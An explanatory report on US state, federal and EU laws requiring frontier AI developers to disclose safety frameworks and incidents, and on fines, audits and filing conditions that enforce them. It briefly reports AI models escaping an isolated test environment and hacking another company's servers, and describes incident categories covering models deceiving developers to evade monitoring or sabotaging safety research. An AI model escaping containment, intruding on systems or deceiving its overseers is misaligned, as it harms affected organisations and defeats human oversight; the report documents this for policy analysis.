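# Mandatory ongoing disclosure by frontier AI developers and the sanctions that enforce it

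## What frontier AI developers report, and what can follow if they do not

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to report, for as long as they operate, on how they handle the risk of a catastrophe. California has had a similar law since the start of 2026, and Illinois will have one from the start of 2027. The European Union also has rules, and a bill in the US Congress would set a national standard. All of these measures rely on disclosure, but they differ considerably in what a regulator can do to a company that does not report.

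New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, runs the scheme. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed this new office within the state's Department of Financial Services in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, did not start until September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with 55 million dollars in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the developers' safety documents. The developers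 pay DIGIT's running costs.

The state may act against a company that does not register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers, a news outlet for the payments industry. It is also unsettled what developers should have to report and how often, and whether the sanction for not reporting should be a fine or the loss of the right to offer a product. Either sanction may fail if the company has dissolved, gone bankrupt or moved abroad by the time the regulator acts. New York's registration form requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns five percent or more of it, and everyone who did in the preceding five years. An investigator can use the list to see whom to look for, but it does not by itself make a former owner liable.

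### Who has to report

The New York law uses two numerical thresholds to determine whom it covers. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach this threshold. Any later training that a developer applies to an earlier model counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer.

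The second number is revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a parent with it), took in more than 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates count, a conglomerate cannot avoid the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. But an independent laboratory with many investors and no revenue is not "large", however powerful its models are. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first crosses the line in 2027 takes on the heavier duties in 2028.

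Under New York's RAISE Act, every frontier developer must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. Only large developers must also register, publish a safety framework and submit regular risk summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The law covers any model that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, even if the company is headquartered in another state. It does not cover businesses that only buy AI products.

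Hochul signed the act in December 2025, negotiated amendments with the legislature, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments adopted California's two thresholds (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, 2026). The two states now require identical frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

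The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition leaves bias and wrong answers, which make up most public complaints about chatbots, to other laws.

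### What sets off a report

A report can fall due because a date has arrived, because a company is releasing a model, or because something has gone wrong.

Some reports are due on a regular schedule. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, unless it agrees a different schedule with the office. Department guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. Once a year the developer must review its frontier AI framework, the published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Every two years it must renew its disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. It must renew the statement sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information goes out of date.

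Fixed reporting dates are useful because the regulator hears from the company even when nothing has happened, and a missed deadline is easy to prove. A filing with little in it is harder to challenge because, on its face, the quarterly duty is only to pass on existing assessments, and the section sets no required number.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a transparency report before or when a developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Smaller developers must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish alongside a model.

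The release trigger has two weaknesses. First, a developer's own framework must describe how the developer decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so the developer helps determine when it must report. Second, a model kept within the company does not activate the trigger, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. The quarterly summaries are meant to cover these internal models.

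An incident report has the shortest deadline. A frontier developer of any size has 72 hours from the moment it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for its incident reports. Much depends on what counts as an incident, and New York's list has four entries:

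- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

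Only the last entry covers a near miss. As worded, the first entry covers the theft of a model's weights only after someone has been hurt, which may be long after the theft.

### Who reads the reports

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

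Incident reports and the quarterly summaries go only to DIGIT and are exempt from the state's public-records law. DIGIT may share them with other agencies, including the attorney general. Members of the public can report a suspected incident, but they get limited information in return. From 2028, DIGIT will write an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders with anonymized, aggregated incident information. It will also publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements.

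The argument for confidentiality is that a company can tell a regulator things it would not tell its competitors. But it also means that only the regulator can check the company's public promises against its private record. If outsiders read that New York received four incident reports in a year, for example, they will not learn whether the reports came from four companies or one.

The RAISE Act requires a large developer to write its own framework and follow it, but does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer can therefore limit its obligations under the framework by promising little in it. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements on the subject, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

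Registration puts a company on an official list once it has filed the required information, without anyone judging whether its product is safe. A licence is permission that an authority gives only after judging that the applicant or product meets a standard, as an examiner does before a learner driver gets a driving licence. New York uses registration, but an unusual form of it, because the law forbids a large developer to operate without a current filing.

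### From a correction order to revocation

A regulator's mildest option is a correction order, which requires the company to file the missing document or fix the faulty one by a set date. The company has to do the work and faces some embarrassment.

Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can sue a large developer for fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for each later one. A developer violates the act by failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit on 17 November 2026 to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). DIGIT itself can add a fine of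 1,000 dollars a day, after notice and a hearing, for a missing or false disclosure statement.

A company at the bottom of the "large" category earns a million dollars in under eighteen hours. But the section doesn't limit the number of violations, so penalties for repeated failures could add up. The attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section.

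An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. An injunction's severity depends on what it requires. An order to file an overdue report is hardly worse than a correction order, but an order to stop offering a model can cost a company more than any of New York's fines.

Suspension withdraws a registration or licence temporarily, usually until the company fixes the fault. Revocation withdraws it indefinitely, and the company must reapply to return. Both are market-access sanctions, which stop a company from offering a product in a jurisdiction. Neither appears in New York's two penalty sections, which impose only monetary penalties. The state's spokesperson did not explain whether the state would ask a court to enforce the ban on operating without a filing.

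The order of severity is rough, since a week's suspension in a small market may hurt less than a large fine. A fine fails against a company that can't pay what a court imposes, which lawyers call judgment-proof, while exclusion from a market fails if the company no longer wants to sell there.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

California's governor signed the state's law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the federal bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped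 for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The EU's dates come from Article 113 of its AI Act.

| Law | Status | Date in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | Start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | In force | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
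| United States, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | None |

The debate over where these laws should go next has roughly three positions. Some people want developers to publish their safety plans and submit to outside audits, with fines for those that do not. Others want to make a developer's right to operate depend on a current filing, so a company that stops reporting must stop selling. A third group wants disclosure to remain voluntary, or as close to it as possible.

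## The case for public reports and audits backed by fines

Supporters of public reporting argue that no state agency could say today which tests a frontier model should pass before release, or what result would be good enough, because most of the people who understand the models work for the companies that build them. They think a legislature that wrote a technical standard now would probably get it wrong and then struggle to undo it. They would rather have the law require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, and fine those that break their own published rules. Legislators could then use the disclosures to write better rules.

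### Evidence first, standards later

The case for public reports and audits backed by fines took shape after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It also contained a section on outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom gave a different reason, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors, but wanted a solution based on an "empirical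 trajectory analysis" of AI.

Newsom then convened a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The group drew on empirical research, historical cases and simulations, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded his next bill, SB 53, in line with this approach.

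In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long defence of the approach. The paper describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. More evidence would make both mistakes less likely, so a legislature can sensibly pass a law whose main purpose is to produce it. "Trust" means that companies design and run their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it, while "verify" means that public bodies check what the companies claim.

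Some developers accept this reasoning. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have preferred a federal law but argued that AI development would not pause while Washington looked for a consensus, and it liked that the bill required disclosure without prescribing technical methods. OpenAI opposed the bill, but in August 2026, after its own models had hacked another company, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Some people who usually distrust regulation also support disclosure requirements. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

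A developer's endorsement is not strong evidence that the law is demanding. The legislature found in the opening section of SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that has a framework gives up little by backing a law that requires one, and it gains a rule that binds less careful competitors.

The larger uncertainty is whether evidence can reach legislators and become a rule in time to prevent harm. Singer and colleagues do not claim that SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up the field of people who can evaluate models, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Such systems would leave legislators much less time to gather evidence under a learn-first approach.

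### How a company's own plan becomes binding

A developer that breaks a purely voluntary safety policy mostly risks its reputation. SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) gives the policy legal force by placing a series of duties on large frontier developers.

The developer first has to write a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, though the act lets it choose the approach. The framework must explain, for example, how the developer decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, protects the weights of unreleased models, and manages the risk from models it uses internally.

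The developer must publish the framework on its website. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The most important duty requires the developer to "comply with" the framework it has written, and the penalty section lists failure to do so as a violation in its own right. The Attorney General can therefore sue when the company's conduct departs from its framework, without having to fit a broken safety promise into a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

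Like New York's act, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption applies only to statements, so a company that departs from its framework through an honest misreading has still violated the act. A court could set a lower penalty, however, because the amount depends on severity.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The same amendments added the good-faith exemption and moved assessments of internally used models from public documents to confidential summaries. The act does not specify how to count violations, so the penalty for a breach lasting months is unclear.

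Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test any model that crosses its biological weapons threshold before release. A model crosses the threshold, but with a competitor about to launch, the developer skips the test. If the framework were voluntary, critics could object, but under SB 53 the release is a violation. Falsely claiming in the system card that the test took place is another.

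### Employees who report

The Attorney General can only sue over a skipped test if he finds out about it, and the people who know are usually employees. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose information, or making them sign contracts that prevent disclosure. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

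Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses.

Employees can enforce these protections themselves, while the rest of the act depends on the Attorney General for enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also award the employee's legal fees.

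SB 53's whistleblower protections are strong but cover few people. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training runs and learns that colleagues skipped a test may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place. Late amendments removed protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. The criticism matters because California requires no outside audit, so the law depends on insiders for information, which is a reason to protect anyone who might have some.

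### What Illinois adds

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed an act on 6 July 2026 that requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit from 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must be independent and free from financial conflicts. The audit report must evaluate whether the developer substantially complies with the act and assess its internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies. Because the act obliges a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must also check whether it does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted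 version of the report, and send both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's Attorney General. Failing to obtain an audit carries the same penalties as other violations, with maximums that match New York's.

Supporters of this position argue that a company's account of its own compliance is more credible when an auditor who has examined the company agrees with it. The audit also takes place every year, whether or not an employee comes forward.

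It will be hard to find auditors who meet the independence test. The developer hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again, and the ban on financial ties may not remove that conflict. People with the right expertise also move between companies, research groups and government. Since working on the Carnegie report, for example, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Illinois could interpret independence strictly and have few eligible auditors, or interpret it loosely and weaken the audits.

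The audits also come late. Under Illinois law, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so nobody will know for at least another year whether the reports add much to what developers had already published.

Wiener left audits out of SB 53, but in February 2026 he predicted they could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### California's first year

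Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries. Early in 2026 it had not yet released its official reporting system, and developers had to use contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal system for classifying risk. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project,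 a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had stated this interpretation in the system card. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove its claim, since an earlier, weaker model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents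 and found no ambiguity.

The dispute exposes a gap in SB 53, which has no rule for how courts should interpret a framework that can be read two ways. Accepting the company's reading whenever the text is unclear would reward vague drafting, but always reading the text against the company would discourage detailed promises. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

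The more serious test came in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced the attack itself, but had no duty to report it under SB 53. The state said the event did not meet the law's threshold for an incident report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener said that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. The late amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm.

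Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, which his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November. His central allegation, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

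The reported legal grounds are older than SB 53. Bonta alleges a public nuisance and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's operations and make it give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither account mentions a claim for SB 53 penalties. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, and those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than 1 million dollars per violation.

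An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

For supporters of "trust but verify", the most worrying allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI withheld information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and of not disclosing the full range of incidents it knew about. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its framework to keep the full text, but it gives no official an express power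 to demand that text or inspect a laboratory. The state has to use its general investigative powers, and if the allegation is right, those produced little of the information it sought.

The public has not yet seen much of the evidence that SB 53 was supposed to produce. The quarterly risk summaries are confidential. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an annual report on incidents, and the Attorney General must give it one on whistleblowers, both with anonymized, aggregated information. The incident report may be very short if few events meet the definition of an incident.

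### Whether publication changes what companies do

Supporters hope that publication will affect conduct before anyone sues. Managers who know that outsiders will compare a release with the company's framework have a reason to check first that the two match. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports this. The Midas Project could make its accusation within about a week of the release because OpenAI had published a framework and a system card that anyone could compare. Publication led OpenAI to explain itself, but the company defended its interpretation and offered no additional safeguards.

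After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened safeguards across its research systems, reviewed its models' activity more widely and notified affected organizations, a spokesperson told CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). But either the widely publicized attack or the state investigation under way at the time could explain these steps without SB 53.

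The law's effect will be hard to isolate even with more data. The act applied to every large developer in California on the same day, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar companies. The leading companies were also publishing frameworks before they had to, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison uninformative. One could look for smaller signs. A developer that delays a release to finish a test its framework promises would suggest that the duty to comply works, while one that rewrites a commitment shortly before it would have broken it would suggest that companies are avoiding the duty by rewriting their commitments.

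### Weak frameworks

The main objection to SB 53 is that a company can write a weak framework and comply with it fully. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made this point while accusing OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard. He told Nolan that the law requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

Penalizing developers for breaking their own promises can encourage them to promise less. Suppose one developer promises outside testing of every model before release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". The first faces a penalty if it tests nine models and skips the tenth, while the second can skip all ten without breaking its promise. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to adopt the second's wording.

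The company can also change a framework after publishing it. The act requires a justification for a material change, but allows 30 days to publish it. A developer could lower a threshold, release a model under the new rule, and explain the change up to 30 days later. This would cause some embarrassment, and the developer would have to avoid misleading public statements in the meantime.

Supporters have a reasonable answer to part of this. A company has to address all ten subjects, so it can't leave out an awkward one, and customers, investors and journalists can see if its answer is weak. Under a learn-first approach, a weak framework is also useful evidence. If most companies promise outside testing and one does not, legislators learn that testing is feasible and that one company is avoiding it.

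That answer works better if readers can compare the frameworks. The legislature said in its findings that the public needed "standardized" reporting, yet SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, categories and vocabulary. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about the meaning of a single company's terms. Comparing several frameworks takes specialists, and most customers won't try.

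Illinois's audits do not solve the problem either. An auditor checking for substantial compliance would have to pass the developer that promised only to consider testing, as long as the developer could show it had done that. The review of internal controls might reveal careless procedures, but it would not show the public whether a threshold was too high.

Once a state had seen enough frameworks, it could deal with weak ones by setting minimum contents. California has made this harder than necessary. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General make rules, but the final version replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the text Newsom signed, those recommendations concern which models and developers the act should cover, not what a framework must contain. The Office of Emergency Services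 may write regulations only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law, but officials who want to require more than companies volunteer will need a new statute.

The legislature can act quickly when it has a reason. By the start of October 2026, less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom had signed two more bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included a full-shutdown requirement, but he returned to the idea after an attack that SB 53 had not required anyone to report.

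## The case for making the right to operate depend on a current filing

A company that faces only a fine for missing a reporting deadline can treat the fine as a cost of doing business. It can estimate how likely the state is to act and how much the state would collect, and compare that with what it gains by staying silent. Some people therefore want the right to operate to depend on a current filing. A company that cannot legally sell its product until it files has a much stronger reason to file on time.

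Suppose a company gains B dollars for each day it withholds a filing, and the state enforces the requirement with probability p. A fine of F dollars a day makes withholding unprofitable once pF exceeds B. If the state can exclude the company from a market instead, the company's daily profit in that market replaces F in this formula. With a one-in-ten chance of enforcement, a fine of 1,000 dollars a day has an expected cost of 100 dollars a day, while exclusion from a market worth 100,000 dollars a day in profit has an expected cost of 10,000. The legislature has to guess the right fine in advance, but the cost of exclusion rises as the company grows. This comparison assumes that p is the same for both sanctions, which may be wrong if officials hesitate to shut out a large developer.

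The filing is also easy for a company to complete. It consists mostly of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company that has lost access can regain it by submitting them. A violation is easy to prove because an official only has to look up whether the filing is current, just as a police officer can stop a car for an expired registration without showing that its brakes are bad. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, OpenAI and its critics could not agree on what the company's own framework required.

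### From licensing proposals to filing conditions

Early proposals went further than requiring a filing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to make developers meet the standards. One option was to require a licence to develop or deploy a model. They thought licensing could burden developers out of proportion to the risk if applied to the models of 2023, and would have kept it for the most dangerous activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate.

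In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would allow developers to deploy an advanced system only if they took part in a federal evaluation programme.

The 2026 measures still put a condition on the right to operate, but they drop the judgment on safety. New York added its condition by amending the RAISE Act. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) on 8 January, a few weeks after Hochul signed the original act. The bill replaced the act's main text with ten sections, including section 1428, which contains the filing condition.

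The federal version grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft defined a large developer as one with annual revenue of at least 500 million dollars. The FRONTIER bill, which the two introduced in July, instead requires more than 50 million dollars of revenue and at least 1 billion dollars of spending on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months. This test would cover many of the well-funded laboratories with modest sales that New York's revenue test misses, but it would not cover a laboratory with no revenue.

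### Four instruments that are easy to confuse

People use "registration" and "licence" loosely, which makes it hard to tell how much power a proposal gives officials. At least four instruments can stop a company from operating.

| Instrument | What officials decide | How the right to operate ends | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing that is complete once made | Whether the required information has arrived | The company lets the filing lapse | New York's section 1428; section 4(k) of the FRONTIER bill |
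| Registration that officials can revoke | Whether the company still meets the conditions for staying on the list | Officials remove the company | Neither measure |
| Licence granted on the merits | Whether the applicant or product meets a standard | Officials refuse or withdraw the licence | The FRONTIER bill, for outside assessors only |
| Emergency suspension | Whether continuing would be dangerous | Officials order a temporary stop | Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill |

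The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains three of the four. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive developers' filings and license independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that assess how the largest developers manage risk. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan for assessing models is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, the organization departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or new technology makes its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary makes no such judgment when a developer registers, so the bill does not license developers.

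### New York's section 1428

*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the official text of section 1428, opens with a ban: no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, wholly or partly in New York, without having a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The ban covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally, which the duty to publish transparency reports does not.

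The second clause requires renewal every two years or after a material change, with no grace period. For example, a private developer that takes on a new investor with a six percent stake has probably made a material change, since the statement must list such owners. On a strict reading, its statement may stop being current the day the deal closes. DIGIT could soften this through its rules on the form and manner of filing. It would be wise to do so, because few people would think a week's delay in updating a list of investors justified shutting a company down.

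The ownership clause is much weaker for publicly traded developers. The five percent rule covers only private developers, while a publicly traded one has to list only those who own at least half of it. Often nobody owns that much, so its statement could name no owners at all, although securities law may require some of them to identify themselves elsewhere.

Every developer must also name a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact, and the primary contact must handle the government's inquiries. This information is useful in an emergency, when an official who has received a 72-hour incident report needs to reach someone who can answer questions.

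Large developers bear DIGIT's costs in "pro rata shares", but the section does not define the term, which could mean equal shares, shares in proportion to revenue, or something else. Under any formula, each registered company pays more if a competitor fails to register, so it has a reason to report that competitor. The ban also covers a company that files its statement but does not pay.

The penalty is small compared with the ban. DIGIT's fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, and the company would also owe any unpaid share of the costs.

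The attorney general may be able to seek more. The act's million-dollar penalties apply when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. A disclosure statement seems to qualify, although section 1428 refers to filing it. The penalty clause is also unclear because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably take it to mean a large developer's frontier model, but a company contesting a fine could dispute that reading.

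### Can New York stop an unregistered developer?

Neither section 1428 nor the rest of the act gives DIGIT the power to suspend or revoke a statement. The word "revoke" appears only in connection with rules that let developers satisfy New York's incident-reporting duty by complying with federal requirements. DIGIT can write regulations to implement the act and can consider additional reporting requirements, but a regulation allowing it to revoke statements would invite a lawsuit, because the legislature listed the sanctions and did not include revocation.

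The act also does not mention injunctions. Its section on violations lets the attorney general sue only "to recover a civil penalty." New York's legislators have written a broader clause elsewhere in the same body of law. New York State Senate's *Enforcement* lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful conduct by operators of AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personal relationship. The attorney general can also seek up to 15,000 dollars a day from those operators, fifteen times the daily fine that DIGIT can impose on an unregistered developer of frontier models.

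The attorney general may be able to seek an injunction under law outside the act. Section 1424 preserves remedies under existing law, and New York's Executive Law has a provision against persistent fraud or illegality. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 863*, which belongs to a different article, expressly treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under that provision and lets the attorney general seek an injunction. The RAISE Act has no such link. A developer could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose. The attorney general could answer that the general power applies without an express link, and that a company which operates for months despite an outright ban is a clear case of persistent illegality. The second argument seems at least as good, but no court has decided the question because the act is not yet in force.

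Without an injunction, New York's ban works much like a fine, though it may still put some indirect pressure on developers. Operating without a statement is unlawful, not just late, so a bank, insurer or government department that requires its suppliers to obey the law could refuse to deal with an unregistered developer. Customers can check DIGIT's published list, but they may not bother, especially if the missing company makes the model they already use.

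### Registration under the FRONTIER bill

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER bill closely follows New York's section, including the three contacts and the different ownership thresholds for private and public companies. It would apply nationwide, require renewal every year, and raise the fine to $10,000 a day. The duty would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

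The more important difference is that section 4(j) lets the US Attorney General seek "an injunction ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section". The registration duty is part of section 4, so an injunction could cover a missing filing. State attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports under the bill could sue as well, though a federal case would take priority over theirs.

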